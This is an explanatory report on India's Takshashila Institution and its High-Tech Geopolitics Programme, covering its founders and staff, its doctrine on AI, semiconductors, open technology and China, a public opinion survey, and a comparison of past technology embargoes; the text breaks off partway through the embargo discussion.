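# The Takshashila Institution on AI, semiconductors and technology geopolitics

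## The institution, its leaders and the questions they work on

The Takshashila Institution is a think tank and school of public policy in Bengaluru, the centre of India's software and chip-design industries. Its staff write on foreign policy, defence, biology, economics and technology. Its High-Tech Geopolitics Programme studies how states use technology to gain power over one another, and what India should do about it. The programme's list of subjects begins with artificial intelligence (AI) and semiconductors, and also includes strategic minerals, open-source technology and quantum computing. The institution is named after ancient Takshashila, or Taxila, a centre of learning in what is now Pakistan.

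### Founding, school and commitments

Takshashila grew out of Indian National Interest, a website that a group of Indian bloggers set up in the 2000s to discuss foreign affairs and public policy. They had day jobs, and many wrote under pseudonyms. In April 2007 they started an online magazine, *Pragati*. The idea of a policy school came up in 2008 over lunch at the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy in Singapore, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Milestones*. Seven people founded the institution in mid-2009: Nitin Pai, Narayan Ramachandran, Sameer Wagle, Mukul Asher, Anantha Nageswaran, Niranjan Rajadhyaksha and Anand Sampath. (Nageswaran became chief economic adviser to the Indian government in 2022.) Rohini Nilekani, a philanthropist whose wealth comes from the software company Infosys, made a grant that October to help it start. The institution narrowly chose Bengaluru over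 Goa for its headquarters because of the talented people who lived in or passed through the city, and Pai has since defended the distance from Delhi as important to the work.

The founders soon decided that teaching was the best way to raise the level of public debate. The Takshashila Institution dates its policy school to 2012, when a first class of 25 took a 12-week certificate course with all regular classes online. The school now has roughly 10,000 alumni. Researchers teach on the courses, and some of them first came as students. *Takshashila Institution*, an entry in On Think Tanks' international directory, classes the institution as a "boundary" organisation, meaning it has only some traits of a traditional think tank. The entry puts its staff at 45 in 2025, up from 19 in 2019 and close to the Indian average of 44.

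Takshashila is non-partisan, but it has never claimed to be neutral about values. The institution's *Takshashila Ombudsman* page lists economic freedom, an open society, a culture of tolerance and realism in international affairs, and its code of conduct requires all staff to "put India's national interest first". Pai has described the institution's purpose as championing that interest and constitutional values, and he gives individual liberty and free markets as his personal creed. *Artificial Intelligence*, the home page of the institution's AI research, states a preference for competitive markets and open technologies. These commitments are best read as premises. When one of the institution's papers concludes that India should back open-source software, the conclusion may well be right, but the author started out leaning towards it.

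It is difficult to judge from outside how much donors could influence the research. The Takshashila Institution's *Pay It Forward*, an appeal to former students, says that tuition does not cover the full cost of the courses, that Takshashila avoids positions that attract partisan money, and that it does not tailor research to a donor's preferences. TI Learning Network, the not-for-profit company behind the appeal, asks alumni to give every year for five years so that the institution has a broad base of supporters. Takshashila also offers corporate training. It ran an early course for Tata Group communications staff and later launched a programme for company executives on dealing with government. In *The Takshashila Institution*, Rohini Nilekani Philanthropies still lists it as a current partner but does not give a sum. The alumni appeal does not break down income by donor either, so the claim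 of independence rests mostly on the institution's word.

### Pai and Kotasthane

Nitin Pai, the director, trained as an electrical engineer at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore and then spent more than a decade making technology policy for the Singapore government, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Nitin Pai*. He played a small part in opening the country's telecommunications market to competition and in rolling out broadband. Between two spells in government, he sold satellite and undersea-cable capacity for the operator SingTel while it was building a cable from Singapore to Chennai. He teaches international relations and public policy, has blogged on public policy since 2003, and writes a fortnightly column, The Intersection, in the business newspaper *Mint*. Most of the programme's papers are by other people, but in August 2026 he and two co-authors published one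 on why China gives away its AI models.

Pranay Kotasthane is deputy director and chairs the High-Tech Geopolitics Programme. Before Takshashila he designed integrated circuits for mobile processors at two Fortune 500 companies. The Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane* lists his publications, beginning with work on a maritime boundary dispute, nuclear fuel supply and the escalation of conflict between India and Pakistan, and later including health spending and defence finance. Semiconductors become a major subject with a paper on a chip partnership among the Quad (the United States, Japan, Australia and India) and an analysis of the strengths and weaknesses of India's own industry. He has co-written three books: *Missing in Action*, on public policy, with Raghu S. Jaitley; *When the Chips Are Down*, on the geopolitics of semiconductors, with Abhiram Manchi; and *We, the Citizens*,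 a graphic narrative on the Indian republic, with Khyati Pathak and Anupam Manur. He also co-writes *Anticipating the Unintended*, a newsletter on policy ideas, and co-hosts *Puliyabaazi*, a podcast in Hindi and Urdu that he started with Saurabh Chandra.

Kotasthane began his career in chip design, where India already has an advantage. The programme's semiconductor project, Siliconpolitik, examines how chips are changing the world's technology landscape and what part India can play. The Takshashila Institution's *Siliconpolitik* argues that India should use its strength in design to occupy strategic points in the supply chain while other governments try to bring production home. That conclusion would suit a chip designer, but the argument is based on comparative advantage and should be judged on the industry's economics.

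### The other authors

Several people who write on AI and chips under Kotasthane came from industry. Bharath Reddy, an associate fellow, spent 12 years building software for 4G base stations, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Bharath Reddy*. He works on AI governance, open-source technology and telecommunications, and runs the technology course. Arindam Goswami, a staff research analyst, headed backend engineering at the streaming service SonyLIV. His interests include technology denial, critical minerals and social security, according to the Takshashila Institution's *Arindam Goswami*. Sridhar Krishna, a senior scholar, was a managing director at the consultancy Accenture, where he worked on analytics and AI. Rijesh Panicker, a fellow, worked on quantum technologies, the subject of the Takshashila Institution's *Rijesh Panicker*, before moving to AI.

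Others have a background in politics or law and policy. Lokendra Sharma, a staff research analyst, covers cyberspace and internet governance and writes a weekly newsletter, *Beyond Citations*, according to the Takshashila Institution's page *Lokendra Sharma*. Anwesha Sen has a master's degree in human rights and international politics and researches AI governance alongside her work for the school. Shobhankita Reddy and Adya Madhavan are research analysts. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, is a fellow and teaches as visiting faculty.

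Staff titles have changed, so older papers may give different ones. According to an older edition of the Takshashila Institution's *Team Takshashila*, Bharath Reddy was previously programme manager of the technology course, and Goswami joined as a research scholar on a social-security project. That edition also includes Satya Sahu, who researched semiconductors and AI regulation, but the June 2026 edition does not. Sen rose from assistant programme manager to programme manager during 2026. By November, Ashwin Prasad Rao, formerly an analyst in Kotasthane's group, had moved to the programme on military technology and outer space. Pai and Kotasthane kept their posts.

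The AI work depends on fewer people than this list suggests. Bharath Reddy wrote or co-wrote seven of the eight most recent AI publications that the Takshashila Institution displayed in November 2026, which were dated from February to October. Goswami wrote the eighth alone. Agreement between two of these papers is therefore weak evidence that two analysts reached the same view separately.

### Chips, GPUs and the contest over them

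A chip passes through three main stages, and a different set of countries dominates each. Engineers first design the circuit, using specialised software that comes mostly from American firms. The leading designers, such as Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm, are also American. They are fabless, which means they own no factories and send their finished designs to other companies to manufacture. Indian engineers do much of this design work, largely for foreign employers.

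The factory, called a fab, then builds the circuit on a silicon disc called a wafer. Machines project the pattern onto a light-sensitive coating, other machines etch away or deposit material, and the cycle repeats for dozens of layers. Taiwan's TSMC makes the great majority of the world's most advanced chips, followed by South Korea's Samsung. Both depend on equipment from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns. China is strongest in legacy chips, the older kinds used in cars, appliances and factory equipment.

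In the last stage, workers and machines cut the wafer into chips, then mount, wire and test them. Firms that do this for others are called OSAT (outsourced semiconductor assembly and test) firms. Taiwan and China lead, and Malaysia has a large share. This used to be the low-skilled part of the business, but an AI chip needs stacks of fast memory millimetres away from the processor, and packaging of that kind is scarce. Almost all of the memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Because so many steps have so few suppliers, a government with authority over one of them can stop production far beyond its borders. Analysts call such a step a chokepoint.

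AI needs a particular chip because of the arithmetic inside a model. A language model is a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and training means running text through them and adjusting them, over and over. A standard rule of thumb puts the work at six operations for each parameter and each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For a model of 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Most of these are multiplications and additions that can run in parallel. An ordinary processor works through a few streams of instructions quickly, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first developed to draw images, performs thousands of these calculations at once. Nvidia's H100, the leading AI chip of 2023, has a peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. If a training run achieves 40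 per cent of that, one H100 would need about 500 years to train this model, and 10,000 of them would need about 18 days. Running a finished model for millions of users also takes GPUs. This is why governments, and Takshashila in its papers, tend to measure a country's AI prospects by its compute, the processing power available to it. Software also strengthens Nvidia's hold on the market, because developers have written years of code for CUDA, its programming platform, and moving that code to a rival's chip is expensive.

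The United States has tried to keep this compute from China since 7 October 2022, when its Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of the most capable AI chips and the machines that make advanced chips. It also restricted the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese fabs. Nvidia designed slower chips to fit under the limits, and on 17 October 2023 the department revised the limits to cover them. On 2 December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and put 140 more entities on its trade blacklist. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Framework, which set quotas for much of the world, including India, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May. In April 2025 Washington halted sales of the H20, Nvidia's latest chip for the Chinese market. It agreed in July to let them resume, and in August Nvidia accepted a demand for 15 per cent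 of the revenue. In late September the Commerce Department extended the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed firms, and in October Beijing announced sweeping controls on rare earths. After Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met on 30 October, each side suspended its measure for a year. In December 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, and in January 2026 the department replaced its presumption of refusal for such chips with case-by-case review. Teer (2025), in *Tech War 2.0*, a brief for the European Union's Institute for Security Studies, argues that China's cuts in mineral exports forced Washington to bargain over controls it had treated as non-negotiable. By October 2026 China had its own AI export order, and Reddy and Goswami both published commentary on it within weeks.

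India has responded with subsidies. The India Semiconductor Mission, which the government approved in December 2021 with ₹76,000 crore (about $10 billion), pays up to half the cost of fabs and packaging plants and supports chip design. Its largest project is a legacy-chip fab that Tata Electronics is building with Taiwan's Powerchip at Dholera in Gujarat. The IndiaAI Mission, which dates from March 2024, has a five-year budget of about ₹10,372 crore ($1.25 billion). The biggest share goes to compute, with private data-centre firms supplying GPUs that start-ups and researchers rent below the market price. The rest funds Indian models, datasets, training and applications.

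### What the programme publishes, and who checks it

The Takshashila Institution's *High-Tech Geopolitics Programme* publishes its long arguments as discussion documents and working papers, while its issue briefs each address a single question. Its policy advisories comment on government drafts, such as the rules for AI in courts that Bharath Reddy wrote about in June 2026. *State of AI Governance* comes out yearly. The programme has some 30 longer analyses and well over a hundred blog posts and press articles. There is also a newsletter, *Technopolitik*, and the institution has a daily podcast, *All Things Policy*.

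*Welcome to Takshashila* says the institution's journal, the *Indian Public Policy Review*, is peer-reviewed. The journal has published at least one study on technology and the rise and fall of powers. Newspaper columns pass an editor, who judges whether they are worth printing but seldom has the means to test a technical claim. *Blogs* describes the institution's blog posts as the researchers' "individual standpoints", in line with the code of conduct, which requires staff to separate their personal opinions from the institution's. Most of the programme's original arguments appear in other papers, for which the safeguards Takshashila sets out are the named author, the code and an ombudsman, to whom anyone may report an error, anonymously if they prefer. The ombudsman, Sameer Wagle, is a co-founder and trustee, and his office can correct mistakes after publication but does not replace outside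 review beforehand.

Takshashila also has rules on how its researchers use AI. The first version, *Policy for Use of Generative AI* (2024), allowed AI tools for finding leads, synthesis, editing and charts, and told authors to write their conclusions in their own words. The second, *Statement on the Use of AI* (2026), commits staff to being "frontier users" of technology. It still forbids them to substitute AI for their own analysis, but it now lets them use AI to structure arguments and iterate on drafts, and it no longer tells them to write their conclusions in their own words.

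The 2026 text states the duty to disclose more firmly than the 2024 version did. It requires authors to disclose all use of AI and to declare any content published without the editorial judgment of a named researcher. In 2024 the paragraph headed "Transparency" merely repeated the one on accountability, apparently by mistake, so only the sample disclosures conveyed the duty. Those samples were more informative, though. In one, the author disclosed having copy-edited an essay with ChatGPT. Its 2026 counterpart is "This essay was made with the assistance of AI", which could cover a spelling check or a first draft. Takshashila recommends that authors keep a record of their prompts, which it may use to audit a document's claims, but they need not publish it.

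## Doctrine: what the programme says India should want from technology

### How technology became a security matter

The programme's worldview is clearest in a short conference paper by its chair, *High-Technology Geopolitics in the Post-Pandemic World* (Kotasthane 2023). The paper opens with a meeting held the week before, at which India's national security adviser, Ajit Doval, led the Indian side in the first session of a joint technology initiative with the United States. Officials of that rank usually discuss arms and intelligence, but this agenda included hackathons, pitch sessions, talent exchanges and the packaging of chips in India. Kotasthane's explanation was that governments now saw technology as a source of national power and wanted to steer it, whereas until about 2018 they had largely left its direction to companies and universities.

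His main evidence came from Washington. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the American national security adviser, called computing, biotechnology and clean energy foundational, and said that the United States would now try to widen its lead over China in them rather than just stay ahead. The United States introduced its chip controls the following month.

Kotasthane extrapolated four trends for the next decade from this change. He expected trade wars to centre on technology. Nuclear weapons make large conventional wars unlikely and globalisation makes a general economic break unfeasible, but nobody understood how far a break in technology would go, and governments seemed ready to pay for one. He also expected breakthroughs, because frightened governments put innovation first. The political scientist Mark Zachary Taylor uses the term "creative insecurity" for this condition, in which a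 country's external threats outweigh its internal divisions. Kotasthane thought companies would move closer to their governments, as Intel did when it dropped its plans for a new fab in China after the American CHIPS Act. He also expected the rival powers to share technology with partners whose strengths complement their own, as the United States was doing with jet engines for India.

Companies have been less obedient than Kotasthane expected. Nvidia, for example, made slower chips for China. He also thought that states had given up on keeping an adversary dependent because they wanted quicker results. Yet the journalist T. K. Arun (2025), in *Why Intel’s Chip Deal May Undercut India’s Push for Self-Reliance*, explained the H200 sales that Trump allowed in December 2025 as an attempt to keep Chinese developers on American chips. Kotasthane's predictions are still specific enough to be proved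 wrong, unlike the answer he printed in a footnote from ChatGPT, which he had asked about new trends and which listed themes as broad as the growing importance of data.

The paper was not about India, and its advice to the country is limited to three closing points: worker shortages in the West would open jobs to trained Indians, Western governments would be more willing than ever to transfer critical technology, and India and Europe could champion open technology together.

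### The Techno-Strategic Doctrine

The Takshashila Institution's fuller account of what India should want is in *A Techno-Strategic Doctrine for India*, from 2022. It has a four-point preamble, five objectives and ten approaches, nearly all of them a sentence long.

The programme sets out what it calls the imperatives in the preamble. In its view, technology is an element of national power, but India should acquire it as a means to peace and prosperity for its citizens. India therefore has an interest in "unhindered access to state-of-the-art and foundational knowledge", in a world order where technology strengthens the values of the Indian Constitution and the UN Charter, and in governance that contributes to human development. India must also prepare for cooperation, competition and conflict over knowledge, skilled people, influence, raw materials and norms.

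The objectives are to make India a major power, to invest in advanced capabilities in the public, private and social sectors, to use those capabilities for national goals, to promote sustainability, and to ensure that technology empowers citizens and protects their constitutional rights.

Under these approaches, India would advocate the free movement of people, knowledge and capital across borders, champion open technologies to protect its autonomy, and seek technologies, raw materials and skilled people through cooperation. It would become "a vital node in the global technology ecosystem", with strong links to states that share its interests and values and whose economies complement its own. At home it would keep the largest talent pool in every technological sector, adopt rules that favour early deployment, let government, business, universities and civil society each do what they do best,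 and promote innovation for sustainability. To deal with threats, it would have top-tier capabilities for information warfare and laws that protect citizens' data, privacy, cybersecurity and "cognitive autonomy", roughly the freedom to form one's own views without manipulation.

A doctrine like this can set priorities against which readers can check later advice. It cannot show that those priorities are right, and this one offers no evidence for any clause. It rests on the assumptions that an open world suits India and that the doctrine's goals are compatible, but some of them conflict. Free movement of capital would let in Chinese money that India has spent years keeping out. Having the largest talent pool in every sector is an odd goal for a country that intends to specialise. The doctrine does not rank its clauses, so it cannot help a minister who has to choose between two of them.

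### Open technology as insurance

Gupta, Gargeyas and colleagues (2023) developed the clause on open technologies into a separate strategy, *An Open Tech Strategy for India*, which they presented as a working draft and invited the public to amend. The nine authors included Pai, Kotasthane and Bharath Reddy, as well as people from outside Takshashila.

Anyone may use, copy, study, change and redistribute open-source software. With open hardware, the designer of a physical object publishes its schematics so that others can make it. An open standard is a public specification that any firm may implement. Openness appeals to a middle power because a foreign government can order a company to stop shipping a product, but will struggle to recall a design that thousands of people have already copied. Several firms can also work from one design, so a buyer does not depend on any single vendor.

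Gupta and colleagues applied this reasoning most closely to chips because the supply chain has chokepoints. Arm, a British firm, supplies the instruction set (the basic commands a processor can carry out) for 90 per cent of the main processors in mobile phones. RISC-V is an open alternative that India can adopt without a licence from Arm. Commercial design software costs more than most start-ups can afford, so they proposed funding open versions. They also proposed that the government's Semiconductor Laboratory in Chandigarh publish the process design kit for its 180-nanometre process, which is the set of files describing what the fab can make. The process is about 25 years behind the leading edge, but start-ups could learn and prototype on it.

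The recommendations on software and standards are more immediate. Governments would buy open-source software unless no adequate product existed, fund the projects their own systems rely on, and require suppliers to list the open components in their products. In telecommunications, the programme favoured Open RAN, a set of open interfaces that lets an operator combine radio equipment from several makers instead of buying a whole network from one.

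Openness protects India better against losing access to foreign software than to foreign hardware. In 2020, by Gupta and colleagues' figures, China and Hong Kong supplied 64 per cent of India's imported telephones, 68 per cent of its computers and 64 per cent of its integrated circuits by value. India mostly lacks the factories to make these goods, and open designs do not provide them. An Indian RISC-V processor still has to be made in a fab, and an advanced one needs a fab full of machines that foreign governments can withhold. Software needs no factory, but a country must still be able to maintain what it has copied. Gupta and colleagues conceded that Indian developers, despite their large presence on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, contribute very little to open projects.

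The document includes its critics' comments at the back. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer and Takshashila fellow, pointed out that open-source code is sometimes fragile because only a handful of developers maintain it. He also thought the government was unlikely to open the code of its national payment system, since it saw no benefit in doing so and lacked the technical capacity to maintain a public code base. Mihir Mahajan wanted officials to prefer open source without restricting themselves to it, in case a project they adopted was abandoned. Akshay S Dinesh warned that a national open-source office would repeat the failures of a state-level one in Kerala. The revised draft kept both the procurement mandate and the office.

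Later proposals extend this idea abroad. *Towards techno-strategic autonomy*, by Sharma and Kotasthane, proposed an "Open Technology Maitri" ("maitri" means friendship), through which India would help developing countries clear legal and policy obstacles to using open technology.

### Collaboration or self-reliance

Openness is one part of a larger argument against trying to make everything at home. Kotasthane gave the clearest version in November 2023 in a podcast, the Brookings Institution's *India’s technology competition with China*. With the programme's emphasis on India's strength in chip design added, the argument runs as follows:

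1. High-tech supply chains have so many specialised steps that no country, the United States included, can master all of them.
2. India is worse placed than most to try, because it has less capital than the leading powers and its companies spend very little on research.
3. A country does not need a complete chain of its own. It is safe enough if it and its partners together have a presence at every step, and if no adversary entirely dominates any one step.
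4. A country that excels at a step which others need has something to bargain with.
5. So India should collaborate widely and build strength at a few selected points.

The first premise is hard to dispute as a description of the present. To support the second, Kotasthane observed that even India's ten largest companies by revenue spend little on research, while government spending is respectable for a country of India's income. He did not estimate what a national supply chain would cost, although the premise depends on that figure.

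The doctrine depends most on its third premise. Following it would protect India from domination by an adversary but not by a friendly country. The United States controls several of the chokepoints, and its AI Diffusion Framework placed India in the second of three tiers even though India was its partner in the Quad.

Arun pressed the case for self-reliance when writing about Intel's plan to make chips in India with the Tata group. He argued that if Washington forbade the sale of some advanced chip, the Tatas would have to obey because they do so much business in the United States, and Indian defence firms could be denied chips made in India. Arun described the three tiers as if they still applied, seven months after their repeal, but a future administration could issue a similar rule. He also argued that China built up its own chip industry because the Americans cut it off, and that a steady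 supply of fairly good American chips would take away India's urgency to do the same.

Kotasthane's own theory supports this. If insecurity makes countries innovate, a secure supply from friendly countries should make them innovate less. But China has advantages that Arun said little about. By his own account, it is the second-largest market for advanced chips, after the United States, so its chipmakers can rely on domestic orders while they improve. He also wrote that Chinese firms now make most of the equipment they need, but gave no figures for output or quality.

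Self-reliance also has more powerful supporters with a stake in it. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software firm Zoho, wants India to create national champions as China did and to keep its technology under Indian legal control, according to Outlook Business' *‘Technology Can Be Weaponised’*. Ministers have promoted Zoho's products, and Tech Policy Press reported that the education ministry directed its officers to use them in the name of digital sovereignty.

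Part of the programme's answer concerns the order in which India should act. In the podcast, Kotasthane endorsed the advice of ICRIER, an economic think tank in Delhi, that India should "first globalize and then localize". A factory that exports has to import most of its components in its first years, and India taxes those imports more heavily than Mexico, Thailand or Malaysia do. India has also stayed out of the later rounds of the World Trade Organization's agreement to abolish tariffs on electronics. Trying to localise from the start therefore raises costs for the industry that the policy is meant to create.

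After the Diffusion Framework, the programme developed its position in two articles for the magazine India's World. Sharma and Prasad's *In the face of Washington’s tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration* concedes that Washington cannot be India's only reliable partner, and concludes that India should collaborate with more countries soon, before further restrictions arrive. *Heads you win, tails I lose* adds that India survived the nuclear and missile embargoes partly because it had already learned the foundations from Canada, the United States, the Soviet Union and France. Its proposals include working with Europe on an alternative to Nvidia's CUDA and spreading AI through the whole economy.

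These later pieces are less warm towards the United States than Kotasthane was in 2023, when he said that India wanted America to win its technology contest with China. *Heads you win, tails I lose* warns that India loses from the contest, because both sides restrict exports, and could also lose from a truce, because Washington would then need China's neighbours less. American policy has since become more favourable to India again. Pax Silica, the US-led supply-chain grouping that India joined in February 2026, promises trusted partners access to the whole range of AI technology, so far without licensing requirements, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). This could be read as support for collaboration or as another reason not to depend on changeable American policy.

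The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Arun would welcome Intel if its presence sped up Indian research, and the programme wants foreign partners so that India can build its own strengths. *Pathways to AI Sovereignty for India*, a post that the Takshashila team discussed collectively, calls indigenous talent for overseeing AI an urgent need. The camps disagree about whether access to foreign technology supports domestic effort or replaces it. That is a question of fact, and the doctrine papers do not contain the evidence to settle it.

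### China as India's own rival

Collaboration with everyone would include China, the hardest case for the programme's principles. India has its own dispute with Beijing, separate from the American one. Kotasthane dated the change in Indian thinking to the Doklam border crisis of 2017 and the years just after it, when officials who had mostly treated technology trade with China as a matter for buyers and sellers began to worry about long-term dependence on an adversary.

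The restrictions began in April 2020, when the government issued Press Note 3. This rule required official approval for any investment from a country that shares a land border with India, and the government presented it as protection against opportunistic takeovers during the pandemic. In June, after a clash in the Galwan valley killed 20 Indian soldiers, India banned 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok. It never formally banned the telecommunications firms Huawei and ZTE, but it kept them out of its 5G trials. Tax raids on Chinese phone makers followed. Kotasthane described all this as "restrictions and even intimidation", though he thought the raids had genuine grounds. He also noted that the government had published no data to support the app ban.

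He favours narrower restrictions than the government does. He would keep Chinese companies out of telecommunications networks, because a country cannot hand an adversary infrastructure on which everything else runs. He would admit most chips, and he would welcome Chinese manufacturers who could help India build capability, much as China once learned from American companies. The government had already made exceptions to Press Note 3 for some of Apple's Chinese suppliers. He did not make a similar distinction for apps.

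Kotasthane defended the purchase of Chinese chips by arguing that China would find it very difficult to tamper only with those bound for India and escape detection. Less than a year later, in September 2024, Israel detonated pagers it had rigged for Hezbollah, which showed that a state could tamper with one customer's goods unnoticed. But the pagers were a special batch of finished devices, and a mass-market chip is a harder target because engineers all over the world can examine it.

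Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council, his fellow guest on the podcast, argued that Beijing has shown it can use almost any trade as a weapon, so India should ask what it would do if the supply of chips stopped. By her figures, India imported $5.38 billion worth of chips in 2021, of which $4.25 billion, or 79 per cent, came from China. Kotasthane's remarks about tampering do not address this risk. A share that large also comes close to the situation he had warned against, in which an adversary controls one step.

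The programme has since tried to replace case-by-case instinct with a procedure. *Securing the Electronic Hardware Supply Chain* (2025) proposes that officials judge each product together with its use. They would weigh how critical the sector is, how vulnerable the product is, how much harm a restriction would prevent and what it would cost, then combine the results in a severity score that determines how strict the policy should be. The same camera could then be acceptable in a shop but not in a power station. Choosing the weights would still require judgment, but others could see and challenge them.

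The programme's preference on Chinese investment was clear before the government acted. *The Reported Solutions for Allowing Chinese Investment in India*, a Takshashila Institution blog post from January 2026, collected the proposals then in circulation, which ranged from allowing stakes of 24 per cent without extra security clearance to withdrawing Press Note 3 altogether. Many officials feared that a Chinese electric car might contain a remote kill switch. The post favoured addressing that risk through hardware security checks rather than restricting the investment.

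The cabinet chose a smaller step on 10 March 2026. Global investors with non-controlling Chinese ownership of up to 10 per cent may now invest without prior approval, while firms based in China still need it, according to Rediff's *Terms Relaxed For Chinese Investment, But India Wary About Security* (2026). The government also promised decisions within 60 days in sectors such as electronic components. Manoj's *What's Changed in India's Approach to Chinese Investment & What's Not* read the change as relief for global funds with small Chinese shareholders, after lobbying by firms such as BlackRock and Carlyle. Bhandari's *India's Press Note 3 Gamble* (2026) questioned whether the promised benefits would arrive and whether the government had weighed the risks.

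Between 2023 and 2026, the government moved some way towards Kotasthane's position, which changed little. But Chinese investment may not do what he hopes. Manoj observed that Chinese investors have tended to do only final assembly in India while making materials and components in China, and that Beijing has become reluctant to let manufacturing capacity move abroad. If that pattern holds, India would gain jobs and phones but little of the knowledge that justified the risk.

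### The survey

In November and December 2024, the programme asked the public some of the same questions. Shet and Sharma (2025), in *Technopolitik*, reported 502 anonymous responses to ten multiple-choice questions. They did not draw a sample, and they called the method "non-scientific". Of the respondents, 202 were from the private sector, 108 from the defence and security forces, 38 from think tanks, 30 from government, 25 from academia and 12 from civil society. Another 56 were students, and 31 belonged to none of these groups.

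| Question | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Highest priority for technology development | Collaborate with the US, UK and France 43.8; develop indigenous technology 36.1; leave it to the private sector 16.9; buy from abroad 3.2 |
| Most important source of national power (first choices) | Economic 35.6; talent 21.7; technological 14.9; military 14.1; soft power 13.5 |
| Policy on technology talent | Improve the market and investment climate 53.4; temporary work agreements with the West 24.9; attract Western talent 11.2; keep talent in India 10.6 |
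| Key partner for critical technologies | US 45.4; Israel 20.5; France 18.1; Russia 12.9; China 3 |
| Model for AI regulation | Japan 35.7; EU 30.3; US 29.7; China 4.4 |
| First priority in semiconductors | Build fabs 49.8; start design companies 44.8; rely on global supply chains 4.6; import chips 0.8 |
| Foreign disinformation in elections | A risk that India can reduce 46.2; a risk that is hard to combat 43; overstated 10.8 |
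| Foreign hardware and software | Controls in critical sectors 53.4; supply-chain policy and cooperation 31.3; controls on everything 13.1; no concern 2.2 |
| Genetically modified crops | Allow with strict testing 52.6; allow selected crops 25.5; refuse 14.9; allow without regulation 7 |
| India's space sector | State agency and private firms compete 60.8; agency does research, firms launch 26.7; agency leads 7; firms lead 5.6 |

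The respondents were people who came across the survey and chose to answer it. A fifth of them served in the defence and security forces, and think-tank staff outnumbered civil servants. The results cannot be generalised to all Indians, although *It's the economy, stupid*, the article about them in India's World, presents them as the beliefs of "Indians".

The wording also favoured the programme's position. Respondents could choose collaboration "for rapid technological development" or indigenous technology "even if it is not the best in class". Given this, a lead of under eight points is modest. Shet and Sharma were also wrong to call 43.8 per cent a majority.

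Their reading of the question on national power has a subtler problem. They emphasised talent, which got more first choices than technology. But they had asked people to rank all five kinds of power, and adding up the ranks, as their own method prescribes, puts technology second, military power third and talent fourth. Many respondents ranked talent first, but many others ranked it near the bottom.

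Answers also varied by group, with respondents from the defence and security forces preferring Israel to the United States as a technology partner by 35.2 per cent to 31.5 per cent. The programme recommends that India build on its strength in chip design, but the largest share of respondents wanted fabs first.

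## Comparing past technology embargoes

The doctrine papers did not settle whether a country that loses access to foreign technology falls behind or builds its own. Goswami's *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, a discussion document from February 2026, addresses this question by comparing past technology denial regimes. These are lasting arrangements in which one or more states keep a technology from others, usually through export controls. Goswami concluded that denial works only when the countries controlling a supply chain act together and the target can neither develop the technology nor get it elsewhere. Otherwise, he thinks, denial mainly splits the world market and speeds up the target's move towards self-reliance.

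### The two matrices

Goswami classifies embargoes with a pair of two-by-two tables. One sorts them by how much of the supply chain the imposing countries control and how closely those countries cooperate.

| | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High supply-chain control** | Iron Gate: nuclear technology | Fragile Bloc: supercomputers |
| **Low supply-chain control** | Paper Wall: biotechnology | Hollow Threat: encryption in the 1990s |

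He rates the Iron Gate as the most effective, then the Fragile Bloc, the Paper Wall and the Hollow Threat. Few countries could make nuclear equipment and materials, and the main exporters coordinated their rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. American companies dominated supercomputing in the 1990s, but Washington restricted sales to India mostly on its own, so India could still build machines and look for other partners. In biotechnology, many exporting countries agreed on common rules through the Australia Group, but production was so dispersed, and many biological materials so easy to make, that people still got around them. When Washington tried to restrict strong encryption by classing it as a munition, it had neither concentrated supply nor international coordination. Any competent programmer could turn the mathematics into software, and many governments did not adopt the American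 restrictions.

The other table takes the target's side. It asks how good the country's own research and development is and whether it has alternative partners.

| | Many alternative partners | Few alternative partners |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong research** | Resilient Transformer: India in space | Determined Innovator: India in nuclear technology |
| **Weak research** | Dependent Opportunist: Pakistan in nuclear weapons and missiles | Vulnerable Dependent: North Korea in advanced chips |

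A Resilient Transformer can emerge from an embargo stronger than before. A Determined Innovator can too, but more slowly and at greater expense. According to Goswami, Pakistan got what it wanted from China and North Korea without learning to innovate, while North Korea relies on smuggled old chips and local production that is decades behind.

Pairing a cell from each table gives 16 combinations, of which Goswami discusses four. His fullest example is India's nuclear programme.

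### India under three embargoes

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor. Canada had supplied the reactor and the United States its heavy water, both for peaceful use. The main nuclear exporters responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This response is an Iron Gate in the imposers' table, and India is a Determined Innovator in the targets' table because it had capable scientists, many of them at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre, but few willing suppliers. The pairing implies that India's success would be slow and costly. Over the following decades India learned to enrich uranium, produce heavy water, build reactors and make their fuel. In 2008 the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade, which Goswami reads as an admission that the embargo had failed.

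That reading leaves out what India gave up. By 2008 its reactors were short of uranium, and to buy more it agreed to open its civilian reactors to international inspection. The embargo still gave suppliers bargaining power after 34 years, so it was not a plain failure. Goswami also says that Russia helped India while Russia was outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group. But *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, a University of Maryland study (Gallagher, Rand and colleagues, 2023), lists the Soviet Union among the group's founders. If the study is right, Russia was helping India as a member of the group.

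Goswami dates the restrictions on space technology from the 1970s. Seven industrial countries formalised them in the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987, because a rocket that can launch a satellite can also carry a warhead. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) developed its own launchers with some Russian help and, according to Goswami, became nearly self-sufficient within two decades. It now sells launches for less than older providers charge. He partly credits "innovative reusable technologies" for this, although the rockets that built India's launch business are expendable.

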